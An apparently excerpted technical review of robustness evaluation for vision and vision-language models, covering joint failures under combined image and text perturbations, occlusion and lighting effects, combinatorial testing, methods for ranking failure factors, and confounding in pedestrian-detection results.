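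Two changes can also alter the correct answer when neither does so alone. Duan and colleagues found this in 8.3% of the suspected joint failures in VLTest, where they edited pictures and rewrote questions more freely than Wan and Wang did. Wan and Wang protected numbers, negations and direction words from editing. Two annotators found the meaning intact in all 300 altered questions they checked, but they did not check the questions together with the damaged pictures.

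None of these checks accounts for each question having ten times as many joint tests as single-change tests. The missing control is another 360 single-change tests, with new random typos and noise, on the questions that passed the first 40. If a fifth of those questions failed, the number of attempts would explain much of the result. The affected share depends on the size of the test. It averaged 16% for Qwen2.5-VL and 15% for Qwen3-VL with three kinds of change on each side instead of five, which leaves 144 joint tests. Duan and colleagues ran 1,000 joint tests per input on six fine-tuned models, using edits designed to find failures, and 98% of the inputs failed at least once after passing the matching single-change tests.

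### Joint failures without an average interaction

When a model passes with each of two changes alone but fails with both together, the changes do not necessarily interact on every scale. In VLTest, the separate losses in the model's preference for the correct answer, added together, were enough to explain five in six such failures. M³-Test gives a similar result for average accuracy. It pairs every picture change with every text change, so if the losses add, the average loss from two changes should be twice the average loss from one. The predicted and observed losses were 4.18 and 4.19 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL, 2.64 and 2.64 for Qwen3-VL, 2.46 and 2.50 for LLaVA, and 2.66 and 2.75 for BLIP-2.

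On this scale the average interaction is almost zero, partly because the sum of the separate losses counts some failures twice. A question that fails with the blurred picture and also with the mistyped text adds to both losses, but it can fail only once when the two changes are combined. This double counting offsets the questions that fail only in combination. An evaluator who compared average accuracies would correctly report almost no interaction, but would miss the 155 questions that passed every single-change test and failed when the changes were combined.

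### Which combinations to test first

Testing only the strongest version of each change takes 25 joint tests per question instead of 400, but it misses some failures. Qwen2.5-VL passed all 25 on 448 of its 540 questions but failed at least one other joint test on 63 of those 448, or 14%. Qwen3-VL did the same on 63 of the 551 questions where it passed all 25, or 11%. Most of these failures recurred when Wan and Wang re-ran the tests. Testing all 100 combinations in which both changes have the same strength reduced these rates to 8% for Qwen2.5-VL and 7% for Qwen3-VL.

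A model can pass the strongest tests and still fail a milder one, because each strength has its own typos and a picture may become brighter at one strength and darker at another. The 25 strongest tests missed Qwen2.5-VL's failures on 63 questions. The model failed more than half of these when the picture change was at full strength and the text change was one step below it. Some of the missed failures therefore come from a different set of typos, and a harsher setting would not necessarily find them.

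Wan and Wang then compared methods for allocating 25 joint tests per question. The table shows the share of affected questions that each method found.

| Order of testing | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering arrays | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest first | 65% | 68% |
| Most frequent failures of the other three models | 80% | 80% |

A pairwise covering array is a small set of tests that includes every pair of settings at least once. It distributes tests evenly over strong and weak settings, but the failures were not evenly spread. Blur combined with neighbouring-key errors was the worst pairing for both Qwen models, which failed it 4.0% and 2.4% of the time after passing the matching tests of each change alone.

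The best testing order came from results on other models and other pictures, so models evidently share some of their weak combinations. For BLIP-2, however, this order beat testing the strongest changes first by only five points, which could be chance. It also saves computation only if the earlier results already exist, because collecting them would take more than 300,000 model calls.

### Occlusion, location and light

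M³-Test does not cover occlusion, and only one of its two changes affects the picture. For occlusion combined with location, there is an older study of lidar. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, divided the area around a test car into cells of 20 by 10 metres. For each cell they calculated the share of objects that the detector missed, which gives a *performance limitation map*. A *conditional* map uses only the objects at a stated level of some factor:

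miss rate in a cell, given heavy occlusion = missed, heavily occluded objects in the cell / all heavily occluded objects in the cell

The data came from four lidars on the car's roof and contained about 20,000 labelled instances, mostly from highways near Stuttgart. The detector missed more objects when they were largely occluded than when they were fully visible. It did best close to the car and slightly worse in front of the car and to its right.

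The maps show two separate effects but do not establish an interaction between them. To look for one on the additive scale, an evaluator could subtract the map for visible objects from the map for largely occluded ones. Without an interaction, the difference would be the same in every cell, apart from chance. Adee and colleagues did not make this comparison, and they might not have had enough data for it. The mapped area, 280 by 100 metres, is divided into 140 cells, which hold an average of about 140 instances each before any division by occlusion. In the map for visible objects, the miss rate dropped abruptly to zero in some cells whose neighbours had higher rates, and Adee and colleagues concluded that these cells needed more data.

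Another of their maps plots the share of missed objects that were largely occluded. This share is highest far from the car, but that doesn't establish that occlusion matters most there, because the share also depends on how common occlusion is. Suppose that occlusion raises the miss rate from 10% to 30% everywhere. Occluded objects then make up 43% of the misses in a cell where 20% of objects are occluded, and 75% in a cell where half are.

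Camera studies often report the effects of occlusion separately from those of contrast or lighting. In the KITTI street scenes, the detector in *Occlusion for Free* missed 27% of largely occluded pedestrians and 3% of visible ones, but the occluded pedestrians were also farther away. The KAIST dataset has pedestrians by day and by night, with three levels of occlusion. *Strip-Fusion* (2026) tests a detector on this dataset and gives miss rates for day and night and for each occlusion level, but not for heavy occlusion at night. Experiments that cross occlusion with contrast or lighting and report every combination are hard to find, even though a simulator could easily produce the scenes.

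Other pairs of visual factors have received more attention. In *The Power of Light* (2026), a detector found a small component, the cabin, 11.3% of the time in low light against a cluttered factory background. With the same background and camera, it found the cabin 72.5% of the time in medium light and 78.5% in high light. In two other experiments, which combined low light with an empty background, the detection rates were 65.5% and 71.3%. Low light therefore reduced detection by at least 61 percentage points against the factory background, but by at most 34.5 points against the empty one, because detection cannot exceed 100%. If only the background differed between the experiments, the interaction is at least 26 points on the added scale. However, the cabin was the only component that did worse on average in the experiment with the factory background.

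*PaniCar* (2025) reports a similar pattern for emergency vehicles. Four detectors recognised a car with high confidence if there was enough ambient light or if its emergency lights were off. Their confidence became unstable when it was dark and the lights were flashing. Neither factor would have looked especially dangerous if tested alone.

*Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026) notes that people who are both small and poorly lit are rare in its real test images, so a poor result for dark images may partly reflect size. The study therefore darkened well-lit photographs artificially, which changes the lighting but not each person's size. Satellite images offer a rough comparison. In *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026), three detectors coped fairly well with moderate noise when each pixel covered one metre of ground. At two metres per pixel, where an object fills about a quarter as many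 pixels, severe noise did more visible damage. The same detectors did worst when severe blur and severe noise occurred together, but that would also happen if the two effects simply added together.

Combinations can also do less harm than the separate effects suggest. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) damaged several inputs at once in models that handle sound, pictures and text. Performance always fell, but not always further than under the worst single kind of damage. The robot model OpenVLA is an extreme case, because either bad lighting or a changed camera view is usually enough to make it fail. Sobolewski and colleagues predicted that correcting only the lighting would lower its risk of failure by 4 percentage points, correcting only the view by 19, and correcting both by 86. In a second robot model, π0.5, the effects were mostly additive, so an interaction found in one model may be absent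 from another.

Some studies use models that cannot detect interactions between factors. *Towards benchmarking Western Bluebird detection in the wild* (2026) fits size, brightness, contrast, clutter and other factors in one model because they tend to occur together in the recordings. This helps with confounding, but the model assumes that each factor has the same effect on the odds of detection whatever the levels of the others.

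### Does the rule from ordinary software carry over?

Software testers have a more settled answer to how many conditions it takes to cause a failure. A *failing combination* is a minimal set of factor levels that together cause a failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) give the example of a microwave oven that fails only when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes, so its failing combination has two levels.

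According to NIST, the US standards agency, most software failures involve one or two parameters, and nearly all involve six or fewer. In one study it lists, of 15 years of medical device recalls, about 65% of the faults took only one condition to trigger, and 96% took at most two. Faults in web servers and browsers tended to take more conditions, possibly because the millions of people using these programs had already exposed the simpler faults.

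Kuhn and colleagues concluded that if no fault needs more than *n* parameters, and each parameter has only a few distinct values, then testing every combination of values for every set of *n* parameters is effectively as good as testing everything. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) applied this kind of testing to simulated driving systems that contain neural networks. Arif and colleagues point out that this kind of testing assumes that most failures involve only a few factors.

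The rule has exceptions even in ordinary software. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) planted faults in programs that control trains. Tests of all pairs of values found 52% of them on average, tests of all triples 57%, and tests of all sets of four 60%. The remaining faults may need five or more values, but the slow improvement suggests that some may instead depend on the timing or order of the inputs, which a list of combinations leaves out. The faults were artificial, unlike most of those in the earlier studies.

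There are several reasons to doubt the rule for learned models. One is that a software fault typically appears whenever its conditions hold, so a single test can expose it, while a learned model may fail only some of the time under the same conditions. In the invented pedestrian example, occlusion and low contrast together cause a miss only 40% of the time, so a test suite that contained this pair once would probably pass. Qwen2.5-VL failed 4% of the time on its worst pairing in M³-Test. An evaluator would need about 73 independent tests of that pairing for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

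The levels are also a problem, because "half occluded" covers countless images, whereas "Power on High" is a single setting. The detector may fail on some of those images because of a pose or background that nobody listed as a factor. Failures also clustered in M³-Test, where blur and a typo caused errors on particular questions but not on most others. The content of the picture and question is therefore, in effect, a further condition.

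There is also no obvious limit on how many factors a failure can need. If each factor lowers a detector's confidence score, the number needed depends on the score's margin. In the earlier example, occlusion and low contrast together were enough to make the detector miss a pedestrian whose score had a margin of 4.5 units. A miss would also require edge location if the margin were 5.5 units, and a fourth or fifth factor if it were above six.

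*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds to the doubt, but only indirectly. It found that networks emphasise interactions among a few parts of an input and interactions among many, but neglect those in between. The many-part interactions have no counterpart in the software rule. However, the parts are pieces of a single input, not factors such as occlusion and contrast, so the finding does not show how many factors a failure needs.

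M³-Test cannot show how often failures require three or more factors, because it never combines more than two changes. Researchers could measure this by taking simulated pedestrians that a detector misses when many factors are present, then removing factors in different orders to find the smallest combination that still causes a miss. Repeating this for several hundred misses would give figures comparable to those for medical devices and web servers.

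## Ranking factors one at a time

Few studies test combinations, so most rankings of semantic factors treat each factor separately. An evaluator sorts the test set by occlusion and compares the results, then does the same for contrast and each remaining factor. The factor with the largest effect ranks first, but different ways of measuring the effect often give different rankings.

### Measuring one factor's effect

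Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in good conditions, 60% of those who are heavily occluded and 15% of those with low contrast. Heavy occlusion affects 0.5% of pedestrians, low contrast affects 40%, and no pedestrian has both. In a test set of 10,000 pedestrians, the detector misses 1,225, or 12.25%.

| | Heavy occlusion | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 50 | 4,000 |
| Misses | 30 | 600 |
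| Gap from good conditions | 50 points | 5 points |
| Error ratio | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| Share of all misses | 2.4% | 49% |
| Cost in overall recall | 0.25 points | 2 points |

The last four rows use these formulas:

gap = recall at the best level − recall at the worst level

error ratio = error rate in the slice / overall error rate

share of failures = failures in the slice / all failures = error ratio × slice's share of the test set

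cost = drop in the slice × slice's share of the test set

Heavy occlusion ranks first by gap and error ratio, while low contrast ranks first by share of failures and by the number of misses a fix would prevent. The gap is useful for judging how much standing behind a parked van raises a pedestrian's risk of being missed. The number of preventable misses is more useful to an engineer with time to fix one problem. Handling low contrast as well as good conditions would prevent 200 misses, and doing the same for heavy occlusion would prevent 25. The share of failures overstates what a fix could achieve, because the detector would have missed about 400 of the 600 missed low-contrast pedestrians even in good conditions.

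None of these measures accounts for how dangerous a miss is. On clearly visible pedestrians in CityPersons, one detector trained by Feifel and colleagues averaged a log-average miss rate of 3.8% within about 22 metres and 9.0% beyond. The validation set contains 348 such pedestrians within that distance and 1,269 beyond it. At those rates, about nine in ten misses would be distant people, for whom the car still has time to brake.

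Each measure also has technical limits. An error ratio cannot exceed one divided by the slice's share of the test set, since a slice cannot contain more than all the failures. A condition that affects 80% of images therefore cannot score above 1.25, however harmful it is. The gap grows with the number of levels, because it compares only the best and worst levels. If a detector finds pedestrians 80% of the time and a factor has no effect, dividing 200 pedestrians into two equal groups by that factor would give an average gap of 4 or 5 points by chance, while dividing them into ten groups of 20 would give one of more than 25 points.

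Correlation is another common measure:

correlation = covariance of factor and recall / (standard deviation of factor × standard deviation of recall)

The Pearson correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely recall follows a straight line as the factor changes, not how steep the line is. If an evaluator correlates a factor's levels with the average recall at each level, steady falls from 90% to 88% and from 90% to 10% both score −1.

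### Size in early object detectors

*Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, 2012) ranked six characteristics of objects by their effect on detection. The researchers used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of about 10,000 consumer photographs with 20 kinds of object. The detectors relied on hand-designed image features, which neural networks have since replaced. For seven kinds of object, one of the researchers labelled which sides and parts of each object were visible and rated how much of it was hidden on a four-step scale. The researchers divided each kind by size into the smallest 10%, the next 20%, the middle 40%, the next 20% and the largest 10%.

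To compare slices, they first had to change the usual measure, average precision, because precision depends on how many objects there are to find. If a detector finds 60% of the objects and raises 100 false alarms, its precision is 86% with 1,000 objects and 38% with 100. Hoiem and colleagues therefore used the same number of objects, about 743, in the formula for every slice:

normalized precision = recall × 743 / (recall × 743 + false alarms)

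They then averaged this over the objects, counting an undetected object as 0. For one detector, whose overall score was 0.302, the results were as follows:

| Characteristic | Worst level | Best level | Gap | Best minus overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.026 | 0.488 | 0.462 | 0.186 |
| Aspect ratio | 0.120 | 0.406 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Visible parts | 0.105 | 0.382 | 0.277 | 0.080 |
| Occlusion | 0.098 | 0.356 | 0.258 | 0.054 |
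| Viewpoint | 0.187 | 0.373 | 0.186 | 0.071 |
| Cut off by image edge | 0.213 | 0.361 | 0.148 | 0.059 |

Hoiem and colleagues call the gap "sensitivity" and the last column "impact", which is the improvement if every object were as easy as those at the best level. Size ranks first on both. Occlusion ranks fourth on sensitivity but last on impact, because heavily occluded objects were rare in these photographs. The researchers worried that a real advance in handling occlusion could look like a failure if people judged it only by its effect on the overall score.

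They also asked why the detectors failed to find 30 to 40% of objects even at a low confidence threshold. Size was the best single explanation. Nearly all of the smallest objects went undetected, and about half of the undetected objects were in the smallest 30%. To measure how much size explained, they used entropy, which here means the uncertainty about whether the detector will find a given object:

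share explained = (uncertainty − uncertainty once size is known) / uncertainty

Size explained only 20%. Occlusion lowered the detectors' confidence but did not make them miss more objects at this low threshold, so its importance depended on the threshold.

The effect of size was also non-linear. A second detector scored 0.00, 0.10, 0.48, 0.64 and 0.11 on aeroplanes, from the smallest size group to the largest. If we number the groups from 1 to 5, the correlation with the score is only 0.43, despite a gap of 0.64 between the best and worst groups. Very large objects were often cut off by the edge of the photograph or seen from odd angles. An earlier analysis of the same dataset averaged over all objects above a size cut-off, which mixes the groups together, and concluded that detectors had only a "limited preference for large objects".

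### Twenty-one factors for pedestrians

Bayzidi and colleagues compared more factors and used neural networks. They trained six detectors on more than 200,000 synthetic samples from KI-Absicherung, a German project on safe AI for automated driving. They then fine-tuned five of them on 3,500 real street images from CityPersons. For each factor, they calculated its correlation with recall and plotted recall against the factor's value, with a histogram of how often each value occurred.

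They kept nine of the 21 as "performance limiting factors": occlusion, distance, bounding box height, crowdedness, fog, road wetness, and edge strength overall, around the person's outline and in the background. Occlusion had the strongest effect. They dropped the others, including contrast, brightness and contrast to the background. Three of their choices affect this result.

The study excluded every pedestrian more than 50 metres away because the synthetic images contained many distant people, who made the other factors hard to evaluate, and because earlier studies had already established that distance matters. This is sensible for studying the other factors, but it makes distance look less important. If recall fell by half a percentage point per metre, distance would produce a gap of 25 points within 50 metres and 50 points within 100 metres. The finding that occlusion matters most therefore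 applies to people within 50 metres.

Bayzidi and colleagues also required that a factor's effect not follow its frequency in the data. A detector may do badly on dark images only because it saw few of them in training, and they did not want to count that as an effect of darkness. But difficult conditions are often rare, so recall and frequency would fall together even if the condition itself caused the misses, and the rule would wrongly exclude it. Comparing two datasets helps, because if a recall curve keeps its shape when the frequencies change, frequency probably does not explain it. In this study the comparison is weaker than it looks, because the detectors for the real images had already been trained on the synthetic ones.

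The rule also suits an engineer's purpose but not a safety assessor's, since the assessor must also count pedestrians whom the car misses because the training data lacked dull clothing. Bayzidi and colleagues advise against rejecting the dropped factors before adding training images to even out the frequencies and testing again. A dropped factor may also matter mainly in combination with another, and detecting that requires a ranking that includes interactions.

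Finally, the researchers chose the factors partly by eye. The edge strength around a person's outline had a low correlation with recall, but they kept it because the plot showed a strong relationship. They may well have been right, since the aeroplane scores show how badly correlation can describe a curved relationship. But without a numerical rule, another team could look at the same plots and keep a different nine factors. Bayzidi and colleagues leave it to future work to set thresholds for how large a loss should count.

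Some of the nine factors overlap, so they are not all separate causes. Distance and bounding-box height, for example, largely measure the same thing, and only a matched comparison could separate their effects.

### Texture or pose in image classifiers

Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, ranked factors for image classifiers. Annotators compared each of the 50,000 validation photographs in ImageNet, a standard test for these models, with three typical pictures of the same class and ticked which of 16 factors differed. The typical pictures were the ones that ResNet-50, a common classifier, had recognised with the most confidence.

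Annotators ticked pose for 80% of the photographs and background for 71%, so the researchers also chose one main factor for each photograph, based on the annotator's written explanation. They then calculated error ratios for 2,200 models. Texture, subcategory (such as an unusual breed of dog) and occlusion were most strongly associated with errors, whatever the model's design. For a Vision Transformer with 84% accuracy, these three had error ratios between 2.02 and 2.11. Pose was among the factors the model handled well.

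However, few of the model's errors involved the top three factors. Occlusion by another object was the main factor in 80 photographs, texture in 283 and subcategory in 586. These photographs make up 1.9% of the test set and have roughly twice the average error rate, so they account for about 4% of errors. Pose was the main factor in 15,031 photographs, or 30%. Even with an error ratio of only 0.5, it would account for 15% of errors.

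Some of those errors may be correct answers scored against wrong labels. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared ImageNet's original labels with corrected ones and found that the original labels were least accurate for the same factors on which the best models did worst. This makes sense for subcategory, since an annotator can easily misname an unusual breed.

In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) found that changing an object's pose lowered accuracy far more than changing its position, size, lighting colour or background. They placed 3D models of 2,700 objects from 54 classes in front of photographic backgrounds. Starting from a standard view of each object, they varied one factor at a time, using 25 backgrounds and 101 evenly spaced values for each of the other factors, and measured how far accuracy fell.

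They tested 11 versions of pretrained vision models with *linear evaluation*, which trains only a simple classifier on the output of the unchanged network, and with *fine-tuning*, which trains the whole network further. Both methods used only standard views for training and new objects for testing. The first two columns of figures show the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Factor | Linear evaluation | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with variation in half the classes |
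|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 42.0 | 50.0 | 60.3 |
| Background | 26.2 | 22.1 | 46.2 |
| Size | 22.7 | 20.2 | 47.9 |
| Position | 5.8 | 6.4 | 45.9 |
| Lighting colour | 2.1 | 3.2 | 49.7 |

Pose caused the largest drop for every model in both tests. The order of the next two factors, background and size, is less certain because size did more harm in five of the 11 fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy on standard views from 72% to 83% but also increased the drop caused by pose. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models cope with changes in position and lighting colour because ordinary training methods, such as shifting an image or its colours, imitate those changes well. These methods cannot imitate a change in pose that reveals the back of a chair photographed from the front.

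The last column comes from a different experiment, in which the training images varied for only half of the classes. It shows how much worse the models performed on variation in the other half. Lighting colour, the least harmful factor in the first two columns, is the second most harmful here.

### Why the rankings differ

| Study | Task | Factors | Main measure | Top of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
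| Hoiem and colleagues | finding objects in consumer photographs | 6 | gap | size |
| Bayzidi and colleagues | finding pedestrians in street scenes | 21 | correlation with recall | occlusion |
| Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | classifying photographs | 16 | error ratio | texture, subcategory, occlusion |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | classifying rendered objects | 5 | drop from standard view | pose |

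The studies disagree partly because they examined different factors, and a study can only rank the factors it examines. Ibrahim and colleagues did not vary occlusion, and Bayzidi and colleagues did not measure texture or pose, apart from the shape of the bounding box.

Both studies of classifiers included pose, so their disagreement about it needs another explanation. In ImageNet-X, "pose" covers any difference in the object's posture or its place in the photograph. Most of these differences are ordinary, such as a dog lying down instead of standing, and classifiers have seen many examples of them. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all 101 poses equal weight, however unusual they were, and trained the classifier only on the standard one. They therefore measured how much an unfamiliar pose can hurt accuracy, while ImageNet-X measured how much pose contributes to errors on typical photographs.

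The range tested affects how the other factors rank too. A study that hides at most a third of each object will rank occlusion lower than one that hides up to 90%. There is no neutral way to match ranges across factors, because nobody can say how many metres of distance correspond to hiding half the body. An evaluator could use the range that covers, say, 95% of cases on real roads, but the ranking would then apply only to those roads.

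Training data can change the order. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the drop for position was nearly 40 points when 5% of the training objects appeared in different positions, compared with about 5 when none did. Lighting colour showed the same pattern. The models had apparently memorised the few varied objects and learned little that applied to others. The drops shrank again as more objects varied. Hoiem and colleagues found a milder effect of familiarity. One of their detectors scored 0.15 on fully visible dining tables and 0.42 on moderately occluded ones, probably because chairs and plates usually hide part of the table in photographs.

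The ranking also depends on the task. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) asked vision-language models to count simple shapes and found that most were more sensitive to random colours than to random sizes. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, by contrast, size affected classifiers far more than the colour of the light did. Size may matter less when a model only has to count shapes, although the two studies also varied colour in different ways.

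### Occlusion and location are several factors

Even studies that agree on occlusion may be measuring different things. ImageNet-X separates objects blocked by something else from objects cut off by the edge of the photograph. Models did badly on blocked objects but well on cut-off ones, although part of the object is missing in both cases. The detector in the table from Hoiem and colleagues also had a smaller gap for cut-off objects than for occluded ones.

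Which part of a pedestrian is hidden also matters. Galdi and Giot tested this in *Semantically Grounded Explainability for Pedestrian Detection Using Anatomical Proportions and Grid-Based Visualization* (2026), using drone footage of university campuses. They covered part of each pedestrian with a patch of that area's average colour and ran the Cascade Mask R-CNN detector.

| Part covered | Share of height | Average precision (%) |
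|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86.51 |
| Head | top eighth | 81.98 |
| Lower legs | bottom quarter | 79.83 |
| Lower body | bottom half | 68.37 |
| Upper body | top half | 35.25 |

Covering the lower half caused a drop of 18 points, and covering the upper half caused a drop of 51. Measuring occlusion as the hidden share of the bounding box would give 50% in both cases.

Galdi and Giot also mapped which areas of the image contributed most to each detection, by switching off parts of the network's internal representation and recording how far its confidence fell. For uncovered pedestrians, the map centred on the legs. But covering the lower legs caused a drop of less than 7 points, and the map then shifted towards the upper body. The map therefore shows which areas the detector relies on when the whole pedestrian is visible, not which areas are necessary for detection. An evaluator who used such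 maps to rank body parts would have put the legs first.

The street scenes in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* gave the opposite order, with hidden lower-body joints mattering most. This was also true for a detector closely related to Galdi and Giot's, so the type of detector does not explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the two studies measured different kinds of occlusion. In the street scenes, a wrist counted as hidden even if it was only behind the person's own back, which leaves most of the upper body in view, whereas people with hidden legs were often standing behind cars. Galdi and Giot removed the whole upper half, including the head, which probably happens less often on real streets. Their result comes from one detector, and a flat patch of colour is an unusual obstacle, so the 51-point drop may not apply to umbrellas or open van doors.

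*SI-SCORE* (Yung, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) tested object size, location and rotation separately, using 611,608 images made by pasting 614 cut-out objects onto plain backgrounds. In the size test, objects filled from 1% to 100% of the image. In the location test, they filled 20% and appeared at 441 positions on a grid. In the rotation test, they appeared at 18 angles and four sizes. The paper reported a model's accuracy at each location as a percentage of that model's best accuracy, so that a generally weak model would not look especially sensitive to location.

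Vision Transformers kept more of their accuracy near the edges of the image than convolutional networks with similar overall accuracy, possibly because convolutional networks pad the border with zeros. CLIP was more robust to changes in location and rotation than a standard ResNet-50, although its ImageNet accuracy was more than 10 points lower.

In this test, however, location means the position of the object's centre, so an object at the edge is partly outside the image. In a corner, as little as a quarter of it may remain. The drop near the edges therefore reflects both the object's location and its missing parts. For the size and rotation tests, Yung and colleagues used only images that contained at least 95% of the object, but the same rule would have removed nearly all the edge positions from the location test.

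### Rankings of recent models

Few studies compare many semantic factors on the newest models, and most recent ones cover only a few factors. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* tested eight detectors, including YOLOv12, a general-purpose detector from 2025. Besides occlusion, it measured posture and body orientation for 194,909 pedestrians. The average miss rate was 6.8 points higher for pedestrians standing with their legs together than for those in a walking stance, and 4.9 points higher for those with straight arms than for those with bent arms. People seen from the side had a miss rate 6.3 points higher than people seen from behind.

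Legs have the larger recall gap, but arms rank first if we multiply each gap by how often the posture occurs. About 39% of the pedestrians had their legs together and 75% had straight arms, so the leg gap accounts for 2.6 points of lost overall recall and the arm gap for 3.7. We can't conclude from these figures that posture itself causes the misses, since people with bent arms may differ in other ways, for instance by carrying bags or pushing prams.

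Other recent work suggests that the effect of occlusion depends on how a model was trained. *PoseBench* (2026) tested how well vision models represent an object's orientation and grouped photographs by how much of the object's surface was visible. DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, had the smallest drop in performance between fully visible objects and those less than a quarter visible. The largest drops were for BEiT, which also learned without labels, and a Vision Transformer trained on labelled images, so the use of labels alone does not explain the difference.

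It would take less work to ask a model which conditions lower its accuracy. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asked models how many of 100 questions they would answer correctly at different levels of blur, occlusion, noise, compression and resolution. Nearly all of them correctly predicted that blur and occlusion would lower their accuracy, but 23 of 25 overestimated the effect of blur and 18 overestimated that of occlusion. They often predicted that accuracy would fall to zero, but on multiple-choice questions it fell only to the level of guessing. In contrast, all the open models underestimated how much accuracy would fall as the number of objects in an image rose, and 22 of 27 predicted they would do about as well with 21 to 50 objects as with one to three.

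In every condition, the average drop of the other models predicted nearly every model's actual drop better than that model's own estimate did. An evaluator with little time to test a new model would therefore do better to start from other models' results on the same task and images than from the new model's own estimate.

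## Telling a cause from a factor that merely accompanies it

Confounding can raise a factor's rank even if it causes no failures. Suppose a detector misses 5% of nearby pedestrians and 30% of distant ones, and backpacks make no difference. In the test set, however, most people with backpacks are far away.

| | Near | Far | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| With backpack | 5 of 100 missed | 90 of 300 missed | 95 of 400 missed (23.75%) |
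| Without backpack | 15 of 300 missed | 30 of 100 missed | 45 of 400 missed (11.25%) |

A ranking by gap would attribute a 12.5-point drop in recall to backpacks, although the detector does equally well with and without them at each distance. An engineer who trusted the ranking might collect thousands of pictures of backpacks and gain nothing. People with backpacks do face extra risk, but only better detection at a distance would reduce it.

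Luminance is the amount of light coming from the object. Distance is the *confounder* here, the factor that distorts the comparison. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) uses invented miss rates for a camera system to show that a confounder can even reverse a result.

| Luminance | Sun (%) | Rain (%) | Snow (%) | All recorded images (%) | Same weather mix (%) |
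|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0 | 7.5 | 11.0 | 8.20 | 5.75 |
| Medium | 3.5 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 5.27 | 5.10 |
| High | 4.0 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 4.76 | 5.85 |

The last column applies the overall weather mix of 60% sun, 30% rain and 10% snow to every luminance level. For high luminance, the result is 0.6 × 4.0 + 0.3 × 8.0 + 0.1 × 10.5 = 5.85%.

In all three kinds of weather, the system's miss rate is higher at high luminance than at medium. Yet high luminance has the lowest overall miss rate in the recorded images, because 83% of the bright scenes are sunny, compared with 53% of the medium ones. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*, and *De-paradox Tree* (2026) lists matching and weighting as the traditional corrections for confounders. In this example, an engineer who trusted the overall rates and brightened the camera's pictures would raise the miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, whereas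 shifting them towards medium brightness would lower it to 5.39%.

### What to hold constant

An object's size in the image distorts many comparisons of detection results. In *What is Holding Back Convnets for Detection?* (2015), Pepik, Benenson and colleagues tested R-CNN, an early neural-network detector, on photographs of 11 kinds of object and found that an object's pixel area was "strongly correlated with performance". Objects tend to cover fewer pixels when they are seen from the front, partly hidden or cut off by the image edge, so comparing front and side views partly means comparing small and large objects.

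An evaluator should not always hold pixel area constant. Hiding half of a person removes about half of the visible pixels, and this loss may be how occlusion harms performance. Someone half hidden at 15 metres shows about as many pixels as someone fully visible at 21 metres. Comparing the two would show whether occlusion does any harm beyond the loss of pixels, but would greatly understate its total effect. To measure the total effect, an evaluator should hold constant the factors that influence both occlusion and performance, such as distance, but not the consequences of occlusion, such as lost pixels.

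Gansch and colleagues separate such routes in a second invented example, a system with two sensors. Dense traffic hides objects from the first sensor and directly impairs the second. The route through occlusion accounts for 2% of the traffic's total effect on misses, and the route through the second sensor for 82%. The remaining 16% arises only when both routes operate, since the system rarely misses an object unless both sensors do. Because traffic also impairs the second sensor, occlusion looks more harmful than it is. The miss rate for unoccluded objects is 60% below the average, but removing occlusion while leaving traffic and object size as they are would lower misses by only 49%.

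Pepik and colleagues name a second confounder, which is that some conditions are rare in the training data. To test its influence, they added artificially cut-off objects to the data. This raised mean average precision by 1.5 points for objects that were barely cut off, but did not help with those missing a medium or large part. Balancing the object sizes improved results for small objects by a few points, though the network still struggled with them. Rarity therefore did not fully explain these weaknesses, at least in networks of that period.

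### Matching similar pedestrians

Changing the training data takes a lot of work. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, propose a cheaper check that uses only existing test results. They applied it to pedestrians in the CARLA driving simulator, which fills its streets with ready-made 3D characters. Each character has a number, and a segmentation model outlined some characters much better than others. The question was whether the characters themselves were responsible. The method compares two slices, such as all pedestrians with character 4 and all those with character 9:

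1. Rescale every recorded numerical feature to run from 0 to 1.
2. Take a pedestrian from the smaller slice and find the most similar one in the larger slice, using all the chosen features except the one under test.
3. Discard the pair if the two are too far apart.
4. Subtract one pedestrian's performance from the other's. Repeat for everyone in the smaller slice and average the differences.

The similarity measure is ordinary straight-line distance:

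distance = √(sum of the squared differences between the rescaled features)

matched gap = average difference in IoU over all pairs with a distance of at most 0.2

Two pedestrians who differ by 0.1 on three features and agree on the rest are √0.03 ≈ 0.17 apart, so the method keeps the pair. If they differed by 0.1 on five features, the distance would be 0.22 and the method would discard the pair.

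Gannamaneni and colleagues trained DeepLabv3+, a standard segmentation model, on 7,394 images from one simulated town. Their analysis covered 24,424 pedestrians, matched on five features: distance from the car, visible share of the body, number of visible pixels, area of the bounding box and position of the box's left edge. They first checked that these features were related to performance. When they paired pedestrians at random, the differences in IoU had a standard deviation of about 0.35. Pairing on a single feature reduced this by up to 13%, and adding more features reduced it further, with diminishing returns.

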